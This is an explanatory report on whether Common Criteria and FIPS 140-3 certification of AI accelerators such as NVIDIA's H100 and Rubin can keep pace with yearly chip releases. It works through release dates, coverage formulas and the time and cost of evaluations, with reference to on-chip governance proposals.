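# Can security certification keep up with yearly AI accelerator releases?

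## What a security certificate for a chip covers and who issues it

On 28 July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) added NVIDIA's H100, a chip for training and running AI models, to its public register of validated cryptographic hardware under certificate number 5446. By then the H100 had been on sale for years, and NVIDIA was already selling its successors.

In security certification, an independent laboratory examines a product against a published standard, and a government body checks the laboratory's work before issuing a certificate. The main government-backed schemes for security hardware are Common Criteria and FIPS 140-3. Common Criteria, an international standard also numbered ISO/IEC 15408, covers almost any IT product, while FIPS 140-3, a US and Canadian standard, covers only the parts of a product that perform cryptography. Both have their origins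 in the 1990s. AI accelerators, which include Google's TPUs as well as data-center GPUs like the H100, now get a new or refreshed design about once a year, so if certification is slow, the certificate may arrive after the maker has stopped selling the chip.

### Why buyers and regulators want certified accelerators

The oldest reason to seek a certificate is procurement. A US federal agency that has to protect data with cryptography must use validated cryptography, and NIST treats data encrypted any other way as unprotected plaintext. FIPS 140-3, the standard set out in *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (Cooper and Schaffer, 2019), applies to equipment that agencies run themselves or that contractors run for them. Those contractors would include a cloud company that encrypts an agency's data on its accelerators. For national security systems, a separate purchasing rule brings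 in Common Criteria, whose US evaluations are overseen by the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP). The rule, quoted in NIAP's *Evaluating Commercial IT Products for National Security Systems*, requires commercial security products for these systems to comply with NIAP's programme and, where applicable, with FIPS validation.

A company that rents an accelerator may worry that whoever controls the machine could read its data or copy its model. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The processor and the GPU keep code and data in protected areas and encrypt what passes between them. The customer can also request an attestation, a signed report that lets it check remotely that the hardware is genuine and runs the expected firmware. NVIDIA introduced this on its GPUs with Hopper, the architecture of the H100, but published little about the inner workings. In *Blueprint,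 Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) had to reconstruct them from patents, open-source drivers and intercepted communications. They could not be certain which of two on-chip processors produces the attestation, since an NVIDIA talk names one and NVIDIA's patents name the other. Ordinary customers are no better placed to find out, but a test lab under contract is, because the vendor has to give it documentation that outsiders never see.

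The newest reason to certify AI chips is the idea of regulating AI through the chip itself, known as on-chip governance. An accelerator would report its location or the amount of computation in a training run, or it would stop working without a valid licence. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes a hardened security module on every high-performance data-center AI chip. The module would check that the chip's firmware is valid and up to date and, where the rules require an operating licence, that the chip holds a current one, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. If a check failed, the module would block the chip.

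A regulator who relies on such a module is trusting hardware held by someone who may want to defeat it. CNAS concedes that vendors do not typically design the commercial versions of these technologies to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. Yet CNAS names no certification scheme in the summary of its proposal. It wants NIST to write technical standards and reference implementations, the US cybersecurity agency CISA to pay outsiders for finding flaws, and the Commerce Department to grant export licences according to the security features on the device. Somebody would then have to verify that a given chip has those features, and CNAS does not specify who. Common Criteria and FIPS 140-3 are the obvious candidates, since their labs, rules and government offices already exist.

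### Common Criteria

A Common Criteria evaluation starts from a document called the security target, in which the vendor describes the product, defines which part will be evaluated, and lists the threats that part should withstand and the security functions it claims to provide. atsec, a company that runs test labs, describes the standard in *Developer intro to CC* (2024) as a common language for such claims, with catalogues of ready-made requirements to choose from. A licensed private lab then tests the product against the security target, following a companion methodology that sets the minimum the evaluators must do. A national certification body (NIAP in the US) supervises the lab and issues the certificate.

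A vendor that writes its own security target can write an undemanding one. Protection profiles exist partly to prevent this. A protection profile sets the security requirements for one type of product, so every vendor's product must meet the same ones. In the US, agencies, vendors, labs and academics draft the profiles together in technical communities, and NIAP now organises its evaluations around them. A regulator who wanted all accelerators to enforce licences in the same way would need a profile that requires this.

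Common Criteria (2022) defines seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs) in its Part 5, ready-made packages of requirements that set how deeply a lab examines a product. At EAL1 the lab tests whether the product functions as its documentation describes. At EAL4 the vendor also hands over its design documents and implementation, such as source code, and the lab searches them for weaknesses. EAL7 requires a formal, mathematical treatment of the design. A higher level means a more thorough examination, but it is easy to misread as a grade for security. A product with two modest security claims at EAL4 may well protect less than one with ten ambitious claims at EAL2.

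NVIDIA has already taken one product through the scheme, but it was not an accelerator. The open certificate database sec-certs lists it as *NVIDIA DRIVE OS Virtualization Software v6.0.9.3.1*. DRIVE OS is NVIDIA's operating system for cars. The record lists the requirements of EAL4 plus one for correcting flaws after release. The vulnerability search assumes an attacker of "enhanced-basic" ability, two grades below the top of the scale. That would be a mild test for a licensing feature, because the likely attacker owns the chip and can take it to a well-equipped laboratory.

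Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, 31 nations, by NIAP's count, accept one another's evaluations, so a vendor often needs only one evaluation to sell a product worldwide. For accelerators, which a handful of companies sell globally, this is an advantage over a purely national scheme.

The lab tests only what the vendor includes in the security target. If the target assumes that the chip sits in a guarded data center, the result holds only for chips in guarded data centers, not for smuggled chips. Part 1 of Common Criteria (2022) also excludes the inherent quality of cryptographic algorithms from the standard's scope; national authorities such as NIST decide which algorithms are sound. Part 1 has since been replaced by a new edition, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026).

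### FIPS 140-3

A FIPS 140-3 certificate covers a cryptographic module, which is all the hardware, firmware and software that performs cryptography inside a declared boundary. Thales, a maker of encryption hardware, gives computer chips, plug-in cards and software libraries as examples, and notes that a module may or may not be the same thing as a product on sale.

The Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), which NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security run together, issues the certificates. Accredited private labs do the testing. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025), the lab works through a set of assertions, which are statements that must be true of the module at the level the vendor is seeking. For each assertion, the vendor must supply specified evidence and the lab must carry out specified checks.

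This work makes up the lab stage. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot*, a copy of the list of modules under test, lists the H100 from 22 February 2024. The government stage begins when the lab submits its report and recommends validation. According to NIST's *Modules In Process*, the CMVP first quickly checks the documents, and the file then waits for reviewers. The reviewers send comments to the lab, which may have to test again or rewrite documents. The CMVP assigns a certificate number only after both sides have settled the comments and made a final review.

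The standard has four security levels and 11 areas of requirements, including firmware security, physical security, key management and self-tests. Level 1 requires approved cryptography in production-grade components. Level 2 adds tamper evidence, meaning that opening the module leaves visible traces. At level 3, the module must also resist opening, and a module with a removable cover must erase its keys when the cover is removed. Level 4 adds protection against attacks that manipulate voltage or temperature. A module can score higher in one area than it does overall. For example, several Apple entries in the register are labeled "SL2/PHY3", which means level 2 overall and level 3 for physical security.

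*NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*, by NVIDIA's certification consultancy Corsec, reports that the H100 reached level 2. CNAS says tamper evidence may be enough where inspectors can examine the hardware periodically, but it wants to work toward full tamper-proofing to reduce the need for inspections. Level 2 is at best enough for hardware that is inspected periodically. The threat model that Gu and colleagues describe for NVIDIA's confidential computing also suggests this, since it excludes sophisticated physical attacks such as opening the chip package to probe the connections inside.

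FIPS 140-3 also has no requirements on a module's supply chain. NIST's *Validated Modules* leaves it to the buyer to consider a supplier's reliability, reputation and ownership. Validation covers only the module, so a product that contains a validated module is not itself validated, and NIST gives no assurance that the product uses the module correctly. The product's vendor may advertise "FIPS 140-3 Inside". The label "FIPS 140-3 compliant" means only that the vendor believes the product meets the standard, not that the product has been validated.

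The gap is wider for governance features. None of the 11 areas covers whether a chip reports its true location or counts its operations correctly. A validation could show that an accelerator signs its usage reports with an approved algorithm and a well-protected key even if the figures in them are wrong. A Common Criteria evaluation could also cover the counting if the security target includes it.

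### Each certificate names a version

Every entry in the FIPS register identifies the version, part number or release that the lab tested and, where it matters, the operating environment. Common Criteria certificates are just as narrow, as the "v6.0.9.3.1" in the DRIVE OS entry suggests. For example, AMD builds a security coprocessor into its processors, and the FIPS register's 2026 entries list that coprocessor separately for the processors code-named Strix Halo, Phoenix2 and Granite Ridge. Strix 1 and Krackan 1 share a certificate.

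NVIDIA therefore cannot apply the H100's certificate to a later accelerator design. Even an H100 can fall outside the certificate after a firmware update, because the lab never evaluated the updated version. The schemes have procedures for such changes, but the vendor has to use them.

NIST moves a FIPS certificate to a historical list after five years, or earlier if the rules change. Federal agencies should not put historical modules into new systems, though they can still buy them for old ones. Validations under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, moved to that list on 21 September 2026, according to Entrust's *What Is FIPS 140-3?*. Vendors can no longer rely on them to supply new federal systems. If a certificate is revoked, nobody may cite it as proof of compliance.

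### Which parts of an accelerator can carry a certificate

In simplified form, an accelerator is a card with one large chip, some memory and a store for firmware. Most of the chip consists of compute cores, which do the arithmetic for AI models and perform no security functions. A few small processors beside them control the rest. In the H100, according to Gu and colleagues, the Foundation Security Processor starts early and checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware for the GPU System Processor, which manages the chip's resources. Another small processor, SEC2, has sole access to an identity key that NVIDIA burns into the silicon during manufacture, and it appears to produce the attestation report. Some cards also have a security chip outside the GPU, which comes before all of these processors in the chain of trust, according to an answer in the NVIDIA forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of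 Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller ...*.

A chip's root of trust is the set of parts that store its keys, check its firmware and attest to its state. The H100 divides this work among several processors instead of using the single block shown in textbook diagrams, so a vendor that wants to certify only the root of trust must first decide where it ends. The table compares certifying only the root of trust with the alternatives.

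| Part under certification | What a certificate can establish | What remains untested | Closest existing case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole card or GPU | The cryptography and key protection of the accelerator as a unit | Functions that the standard or the security target omits | H100 Tensor Core GPU, FIPS 140-3 |
| Root of trust | Safe storage of keys, sound signature checks | Whether the rest of the chip obeys the root of trust | NVIDIA Vera PSC, FIPS 140-3 |
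| Firmware that enforces a rule | That the code does what the security target claims | The hardware underneath, unless the target includes it | NVIDIA DRIVE OS Virtualization Software, Common Criteria |

NVIDIA's Vera PSC received certificate 5600 on 23 November 2026. Vera is a server processor, and PSC stands for Platform Security Controller, which NVIDIA defines as the embedded security engine in some of its hardware. Other companies certify even smaller parts. Google has certificates for a random number generator, and Qualcomm has a series of them for its "Crypto Engine Core". A smaller block gives the lab less to examine and the vendor fewer reasons to change it in the next generation, but it leaves more of the accelerator outside the certificate.

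CNAS's licence check would involve all three rows of the table. The root of trust verifies the signature on the licence, firmware checks whether the licence is still current, and some connection on the chip has to stop the compute cores if it is not. A FIPS 140-3 certificate for the security module would cover the signature check, but not the connection to the cores if that lies outside the module's boundary. An attacker who cut the connection could run the accelerator without a licence, even though the certified module still worked as tested.

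## Setting the deadline from release dates and years in service

Whether a certificate comes in time depends on how long the chip sells and how long it then stays in service. The certification lag is the number of months from a product's first volume shipment to its certificate. It can be much shorter than the evaluation, because a vendor may start the evaluation before volume shipments begin. An 18-month evaluation that begins a year before the first volume shipment leaves a lag of six months.

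### Release dates

The first volume shipment can be hard to date. When NVIDIA launched Rubin, its newest architecture, on 5 January 2026, it described the platform as already in full production, though its partners would have products only in the second half of the year. NVIDIA later said production shipments would start in the fall, but the first racks that brought in revenue shipped in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*. Rubin then earned $20 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*), nearly a fifth of the $107.6 billion in data-center revenue that NVIDIA announced. August is therefore a fair starting point. Counting from January would add seven months to the lag of any Rubin certificate, although hardly any customers had the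 chips in those months.

The table gives the dates for NVIDIA's data-center parts since 2020 and for its main competitors' parts from late 2023 to the end of 2025. Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS) mostly rent out their chips instead of selling them, so the last column gives the month when each of their chips became generally available to cloud customers.

| Part | Type of release | Announced | First volume shipment or general availability |
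|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 (Ampere) | New architecture | May 2020 | Mid-2020 |
| NVIDIA H100 (Hopper) | New architecture | March 2022 | October 2022 |
| NVIDIA H200 (Hopper) | Refresh | November 2023 | Second quarter of 2024 |
| NVIDIA B200 and GB200 (Blackwell) | New architecture | March 2024 | Late 2024 |
| NVIDIA B300 and GB300 (Blackwell Ultra) | Refresh | March 2025 | Mid-2025 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | New architecture | January 2026 | August 2026 |
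| NVIDIA Rubin Ultra | Refresh | On the roadmap | 2027 (planned) |
| NVIDIA Feynman | New architecture | On the roadmap | 2028 (planned) |
| AMD Instinct MI300X | New architecture | December 2023 | December 2023 |
| AMD Instinct MI325X | Refresh | October 2024 | Fourth quarter of 2024 |
| AMD Instinct MI350 series | New architecture | June 2025 | Mid-2025 |
| Google TPU, Trillium | New design | May 2024 | December 2024 |
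| Google TPU, Ironwood | New design | April 2025 | November 2025 |
| AWS Trainium2 | New design | November 2023 | December 2024 |
| AWS Trainium3 | New design | December 2024 | December 2025 |

NVIDIA publishes its release plans well in advance. The yearly schedule first appeared in a financial presentation in October 2023, according to The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia* (2026). In June 2024 the company named Rubin for 2026 and Rubin Ultra for 2027, as Constellation Research reported in *Nvidia outlines roadmap including Rubin GPU platform, new Arm-based CPU Vera*. The first Rubin racks shipped 26 months later, in 2026, as planned. After Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's co-founder and chief executive, resigned in November 2026, the company said on its next earnings call that Rubin Ultra was still due in 2027 and Feynman in 2028, according to Kerravala (2026), in *What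 we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*. A vendor or a lab can therefore plan around these dates, at least to the nearest half-year.

### New architectures and yearly refreshes

NVIDIA plans to release a new GPU architecture every couple of years and update the family every year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026). In practice, new architectures come in even years and refreshes in odd years, although the H200 broke this pattern. The interval between architectures has shrunk, from more than two years between the first A100 and H100 shipments to less than two between Blackwell and Rubin.

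The security hardware appears to change with each new architecture, which is less often than NVIDIA releases chips. NVIDIA calls Rubin's confidential computing the third generation. Hopper's was the first, so Blackwell's must be the second, which means the company counts generations by architecture and doesn't count refreshes separately.

Rubin adds major security features that were not in the H100 that NIST validated. Its confidential computing spans a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 Vera processors, including the NVLink connections between the GPUs, whereas Hopper's could run on one GPU and its host processor. To evaluate the feature as customers use it, a lab would have to examine several kinds of chip and the links between them. The same racks contain BlueField-4, a data processor whose new trust architecture, ASTRA, gives the operator a single point of control for isolating customers from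 one another.

A refresh can leave much more of the design unchanged. The Next Platform reports that Rubin Ultra puts four GPU chips in a package, where Rubin has two, and uses newer memory. If NVIDIA reuses the chip unchanged, the small security processors on it also stay the same, and a lab could rely on much of its earlier work. Blackwell Ultra changed more, since the B300 reaches 15 petaflops in the lowest-precision arithmetic, compared with 10 for the B200. Faster compute cores don't necessarily affect the security processors beside them, but the vendor has to show the lab that they did not.

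Even a modest refresh is a new part and needs at least an amended listing. The vendor therefore has about two years before the next major change to the security hardware, but only about one year before the next part that its certificate does not list.

### How long accelerators stay on sale and in service

A refresh quickly takes over most sales. In the quarter to October 2025, about a year after the original Blackwell parts first shipped, the GB300 reached two-thirds of Blackwell revenue, according to VectorShift's summary of NVIDIA's results. By January 2026, the B300 brought in most of NVIDIA's AI revenue and the H100 less than 10%, as The Decoder reported in *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The H100 had been shipping for 39 months by then. A small share of NVIDIA's revenue is still a lot of chips, but a buyer who waited that long for a certificate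 would have missed the period when most others bought.

Operators keep accelerators running for much longer than the year between releases. One indication is the depreciation period, the number of years over which a company spreads the cost of equipment in its accounts. In 2025 Alphabet depreciated its servers over six years and Meta over five and a half. Amazon had just cut the period for some of its servers from six years to five, and gave the pace of AI development as a reason. These periods are accounting estimates for servers of all kinds, so they are only a rough guide to when an operator will stop using an accelerator.

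Rental prices are more direct evidence. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Confirms Vera Rubin Launch In Q3 With Volume Ramp by Q4* quotes Colette Kress, NVIDIA's finance chief, as saying that H100 rental prices had risen 20% since the start of the year, and those of the A100, then about six years old, nearly 15%. NVIDIA has an interest in presenting its products as durable, but rental prices would not have risen if customers no longer wanted the chips. The increase does reflect a shortage of computing power. In a glut, operators would have more reason to replace old chips with new ones to make better use of their electricity and floor space.

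Contracts also keep chips in place. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing power on long-term contracts, so *AI Chip Users Documentation*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, assumes that the chips stay in OpenAI's fleet for several years. Epoch AI also estimates that at the end of 2024, Hopper accounted for 77% of NVIDIA's installed computing power, Ampere for 21% and Volta, which dates from 2017, for 2%. Volta's share was small mainly because NVIDIA had sold so much newer hardware, and its capacity was still about three-quarters of its peak.

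A chip's service life can reasonably be taken as five to six years, compared with perhaps two years of substantial sales. Chips also go into use soon after delivery. Kerravala reports that the largest cloud companies brought Rubin into production in about a month, half the time Blackwell had taken, so chips delivered before certification is finished are used without it.

### Three tests of "in time"

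"In time" can mean different things to a buyer, a regulator and a vendor, and each meaning has its own test:

- **Sales test:** the share of a generation's sales that the vendor makes after the certificate arrives. This matters to a buyer who may only purchase certified hardware.
- **Coverage test:** the share of all installed computing power that is under certificate on a given day. A regulator who relies on licence checks or usage reports needs this number, because an uncertified chip can train a model as well as a certified one.
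- **Remaining-life test:** the months of service that a chip has left when its certificate arrives. This helps a vendor or customer decide whether a late certificate is still worth paying for.

The last two tests assume that a certificate also applies to chips already in the field. This is true if those chips have the hardware version the lab tested and the operator can install the tested firmware. If the lab finds a flaw that only new silicon can fix, the chips sold before the fix can never be certified.

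### The sales test

If a part sells at a steady rate for S months and its certificate arrives L months after the first shipment, the share of sales still to come is 1 − L/S, or zero once L reaches S. For a part that sells for 24 months, a six-month lag leaves 75% of sales and a 12-month lag leaves half. The H100's lag was about 45 months, counted from October 2022. If it sold for 24 months, its certificate came about 21 months after the last sale.

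The result depends heavily on how long the part sells. A refresh that sells for only 12 months before the next part replaces it would have half its sales left after a six-month lag and none after 12 months. A part that sells for 36 months would have two-thirds of its sales left after a 12-month lag.

Sales of a new part also usually start slowly, so a late certificate misses fewer of them than it would if sales were even. Epoch AI estimates that Hopper's installed computing power at the end of 2023 was only about 15% of what it was a year later. A certificate issued then, roughly 12 months into volume sales, would still have come before about 85% of the Hopper capacity that NVIDIA had sold by the end of 2024, compared with 50% under the even-sales assumption.

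Hopper is a generous example because its sales took off with the boom that followed ChatGPT, and because the estimate combines the H100 with the H200, a separate part that the H100's certificate does not name. Rubin's sales started much faster, with $20 billion in the first quarter, though NVIDIA expected shipments to keep growing through the first half of 2027, according to Wccftech. The share of Rubin's sales left after a given lag probably lies between the even-sales figure and Hopper's.

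### The coverage test

Installed computing power grows so fast that recent chips make up most of it. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. We can use that rate to calculate how much of the total comes from chips older than a given age.

Let the computing power sold per month be s · 2^(t/9), where t is the time in months and s is the rate at t = 0. The total sold up to time t is the sum over all earlier months, which comes to (9/ln 2) · s · 2^(t/9). The total as it stood L months earlier is the same expression with t − L in place of t. Dividing the earlier total by the later one cancels everything except

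2^(−L/9),

which is the share of computing power sold more than L months ago.

Suppose every part is certified L months after it first ships. Any chip sold more than L months ago is then certified, because its part first shipped at least that long ago. The formula therefore gives a minimum for coverage. Actual coverage falls to this minimum the day before a new part is certified, if the vendor stopped selling the old part as soon as the new one shipped.

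The table shows this minimum for four lags. The 9-month column uses You's growth rate, and the columns beside it use faster and slower rates. The last column, a check against Epoch AI's estimates for NVIDIA, gives the computing power installed 6, 12, 24 and 45 months before the end of 2024 divided by the amount installed at that date.

| Certification lag | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 9 months | Doubling every 12 months | NVIDIA estimates, end of 2024 |
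|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 55% | 63% | 71% | 61% |
| 12 months | 30% | 40% | 50% | 36% |
| 24 months | 9% | 16% | 25% | 22% |
| 45 months | 1% | 3% | 7% | 5% |

The formula fits the NVIDIA estimates fairly well, even though growth in those years was very uneven. If the whole industry had the H100's lag, the share of installed computing power covered by certificates would fall as low as 3%.

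Coverage can be much higher on other days. If a vendor ships a new architecture every 24 months and gets each certificate six months after release, all its chips are certified for the 18 months between the certificate and the next release. Coverage then falls from 100% to 63% over the next six months and returns to 100% when the new certificate arrives. The average over the whole cycle is about 95%.

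With a 45-month lag, coverage does not recover in this way. By the time one architecture gets its certificate, the next has been shipping for 21 months, and coverage peaks at about 20%. If each yearly refresh also needs its own 45-month evaluation, the peak is about 8%.

The growth rate is the most important assumption. Epoch AI earlier estimated that total capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling about every seven months. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, close to You's figure. Epoch AI sees some evidence in the sales data that growth is slowing, but the trend is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Rubin, which had contributed no sales by July 2026. Slower growth would make certification easier because older chips would make up more of the total.

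Ignoring retirements has little effect on minimum coverage. At a 9-month doubling, chips more than five years old account for only 1% of all the computing power ever sold. If operators scrapped them all, minimum coverage at a 24-month lag would fall from 16% to 15%.

Counting chips instead of computing power would raise the percentages, because part of the growth in computing power comes from more powerful chips. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs rose by about 65% in the third quarter of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, while their combined computing power doubled, according to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. Computing power is the better measure for AI regulation because it limits the size of training runs.

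The same formula gives the longest lag that keeps at least a share c of computing power certified every day, which is 9 · log₂(1/c) months. The limit is nine months for half, just under three months for 80%, and less than a month and a half for 90%. A regulator who wants nearly all computing power certified at all times therefore needs the certificate to be issued by the first shipment.

### The remaining-life test

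A slow certificate looks much better when measured against a chip's service life. If a chip runs for six years, a 12-month lag leaves the first units 60 months of certified service, and a 24-month lag leaves 48. Even a 45-month lag leaves 27 months, or 15 if operators retire the chips after five years. Units sold at the end of a 24-month sales run would retire two years later than the first ones. A customer with thousands of H100s could therefore still benefit from the July 2026 certificate, for example by using the chips for federal work that requires validated cryptography.

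Getting a FIPS certificate very early has a drawback, because NIST moves certificates to the historical list after five years. If a chip is certified six months after it first ships, its certificate moves to that list 66 months after the first shipment. By then the oldest chips are close to retirement, but those sold at the end of the sales run have 30 months of service left. The vendor would have to renew the validation to keep them eligible for new federal systems.

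A chip's months in service after a late certificate are also worth less to a regulator than the months before it. Epoch AI finds that about four years after NVIDIA introduces a chip generation, that generation and all earlier ones combined tend to fall below half of installed NVIDIA computing power. Ampere's own share dropped to 47% in early 2024, less than four years after the first A100s shipped. A certificate that takes 45 months arrives at about that point, when newer chips already provide most of the computing power.

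## Estimating the time and cost of a Common Criteria evaluation

Vendors need each certificate within nine months of first shipment to keep at least half of all installed computing power certified at all times. Published figures for EAL4 evaluations alone range from four months to two years, so it is hard to tell whether a Common Criteria evaluation can be finished within nine months. NVIDIA chose EAL4 for DRIVE OS, and it is also a plausible level for an accelerator's root of trust because the lab sees both the design and the code.

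### The steps of an evaluation

The Spanish security company jtsec publishes a week-by-week plan for an EAL4 evaluation. It starts with the security target and ends after 27 weeks, when the certification body finishes its review.

| Task | Who does it | Weeks of the plan | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the security target | Consultant | 1–2 | 2 weeks |
| Apply for evaluation | Consultant | 1 | 1 week |
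| Write the design documents | Consultant | 3–6 | 4 weeks |
| Write the user guidance | Consultant | 3–4 | 2 weeks |
| Prepare the test documents | Consultant | 5–7 | 3 weeks |
| Write the life-cycle documents | Consultant | 7–9 | 3 weeks |
| Evaluate the security target | Lab | 3–6 | 4 weeks |
| Analyse the design | Lab | 7–12 | 6 weeks |
| Check the user guidance | Lab | 7–9 | 3 weeks |
| Test the functions | Lab | 10–14 | 5 weeks |
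| Look for vulnerabilities | Lab | 13–19 | 7 weeks |
| Check the life cycle | Lab | 15–19 | 5 weeks |
| Review the lab's results | Certification body | 20–27 | 8 weeks |

The tasks add up to 53 weeks, but jtsec fits them into 27 by running many of them in parallel. The lab starts reading the design documents as soon as the consultant finishes them, and it starts testing before it has finished reading. If the lab rejects a document and the vendor has to rewrite it, the schedule slips almost immediately.

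The security target comes first because the lab evaluates everything else against it. jtsec allows two weeks for writing it, which is little time to decide where a root of trust ends. NVIDIA took far longer for DRIVE OS. Its *Security Target* (NVIDIA, 2025) lists 14 versions, written between August 2024 and December 2025. NVIDIA changed the scope less than two months after the first draft and revised the document again in May 2025, after a code review and a change of product version.

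The design documents describe the product's interfaces and internal modules. EAL4 also requires the implementation, which for a chip means the firmware and the code from which engineers generate the circuits. The life-cycle documents explain how the vendor controls versions, protects its development sites and delivers the product. *Information Assurance* (2006), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), cites US lab officials' estimate that completing all this paperwork took about six months on average before testing could begin. In jtsec's plan, a consultant completes it in nine weeks. Experience accounts for some of the difference, as GAO notes that vendors who keep their documents up to date can get through later evaluations faster and more cheaply.

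The lab then checks the documents against one another and against the product. Brown (2026), of the Dutch certification body TrustCB, describes one such evaluation in *Certification Report NVIDIA DRIVE OS Virtualization Software v6.0.9.3.1*. The lab, SGS Brightsight, repeated NVIDIA's complete test plan and added a few tests of its own. It also audited three NVIDIA sites in Reno and Santa Clara. A root of trust would probably require audits at other companies too, because NVIDIA does not manufacture its own chips.

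Looking for vulnerabilities is the lab's longest task in jtsec's plan. The lab spent three weeks attacking DRIVE OS, with a week each on mishandled input, hidden functions and weak checks of data authenticity. All the attacks went through software. If a chip's owner may want to disable its licence check, the lab also has to attack the hardware, for example by disturbing the supply voltage just as the chip verifies a signature. That takes special equipment and many attempts, so three weeks is a minimum for a root of trust.

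The certification body's review can take longer than jtsec's eight weeks. A lab finished its reports on two network-access products from the software company Ivanti on 15 December 2023, and NIAP certified them ten weeks later, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Management Advisory* (2025). Ivanti disclosed five vulnerabilities during those ten weeks. The lab searched for vulnerabilities again and repeated some of its tests, but NIAP issued the certificates without knowing about the fifth vulnerability. The Inspector General has recommended that NIAP search for new vulnerabilities just before it certifies a product, and send the product back to the lab if it finds one. This would make the certificate more trustworthy, but the possibility of a return to the lab would make the certification date harder to predict.

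### What NVIDIA had evaluated, and how long it took

DRIVE OS received its certificate on 19 February 2026, 18 months after the first draft of the security target. That is nearly three times as long as jtsec's plan. According to NVIDIA's version history, the company worked through a first list of action items in January 2025. It then corrected the security target after each of three evaluation meetings, finishing these rounds of corrections in August, October and November. The final version followed on 1 December, but the site audit reports are dated 17 February 2026, two days before the certificate, so the audits may have delayed the end of the project.

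The installation guide for the certified version is dated March 2025, so customers probably had the software for about 11 months before the certificate arrived. The software runs on Orin, an NVIDIA chip for cars. NVIDIA (2025) announced in January 2025 that the latest version of its driving platform would use a newer chip, Thor. The certificate arrived more than a year after that announcement, even though products change more slowly in the car business than in data centers.

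For anyone hoping to certify an accelerator, the scope matters as much as the schedule. The certificate covers a hypervisor, the software that keeps several operating systems apart on one chip. NVIDIA's security target excludes the Orin hardware and the firmware responsible for secure boot. The lab therefore assumed that most functions of a root of trust worked correctly and did not examine them during the 18 months.

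The project used no shortcuts that would be unavailable to a later one. Brown reports that the lab reused no earlier results, and sec-certs lists no protection profile for the certificate. A second evaluation by the same company should go faster, at least for the documents and audits.

### Why the published figures disagree

Young's *Common Criteria Evaluations*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, has the most detailed cost figures. It gives $100,000 to $170,000 and four to six months for EAL2, and $300,000 to $750,000 and one to two years for EAL4. The slides date from a time when only 26 governments recognised Common Criteria. *Common Criteria EAL4+ evaluation within 4 months*, from the testing lab CCLab, and QIMA's *Common Criteria in 2026* both advertise a much shorter time of four months for EAL4+, which is EAL4 with at least one requirement beyond the standard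 package.

Government schemes also provide some dates. The January 2009 version of NIAP's list *Products and Protection Profiles in Evaluation* gives a kickoff date and an expected completion date for each product. The more recent *Canadian Common Criteria Program Instructions* (2025), from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, set a time limit.

| Source | Date | Level | Time | Period covered |
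|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | 2006 | All levels | About 6 months | Vendor's documents, before testing |
| NIAP list, two software products | January 2009 | EAL2+ | 23 and 38 months | Kickoff to expected completion |
| NIAP list, Alcatel-Lucent firewall | January 2009 | EAL4+ | 12 months | Kickoff to expected completion |
| Young | Undated | EAL2 | 4–6 months | Not specified |
| Young | Undated | EAL4 | 1–2 years | Not specified |
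| jtsec | Undated | EAL4 | 27 weeks | Start of security target to end of review |
| CCLab and QIMA | 2025–2026 | EAL4+ | 4 months | Evaluation, with preparation sold separately |
| Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | 2025 | Mostly profiles and EAL2 | 6 months | Public listing to completion |
| NVIDIA DRIVE OS | 2024–2026 | EAL4+ | 18 months | First draft of security target to certificate |

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring between different start and end points. GAO noted in 2006 that vendors counted from the decision to seek an evaluation to the receipt of the certificate, while labs counted from the signing of the contract to the end of testing. In jtsec's plan, the lab works for 17 weeks, or about four months, from week 3 to week 19. A lab could therefore advertise this project as a four-month evaluation, although the vendor would wait more than six months for the certificate,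 plus whatever time it had spent choosing a lab and negotiating the contract. CCLab's and QIMA's offers are believable if they count only the lab's time. The two offers are so similar, down to the "agile" methods, that they hardly count as two independent pieces of evidence.

Rework is harder to plan for. NIAP officials told GAO that labs found software flaws in nearly all products and that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. One lab found flaws in the documents of all 90 products it had evaluated. The three products in the table from NIAP's 2009 list had all slipped two or three months past their original completion dates. Their levels do not explain the differences in evaluation time, since the EAL4 firewall was expected to take about half as long as the faster EAL2 product. GAO suggests that vendors finish sooner when they take an active part and fix flaws promptly.

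The 2009 dates probably exaggerate the typical duration, because they come from a list of unfinished products, where slow evaluations are overrepresented because they stay on the list longer. GAO's chart of evaluation times, based on data from the labs, has a scale that runs to 25 months for EAL2 to EAL4. This fits Young's upper limit of two years better than it fits the slowest product's 38 months.

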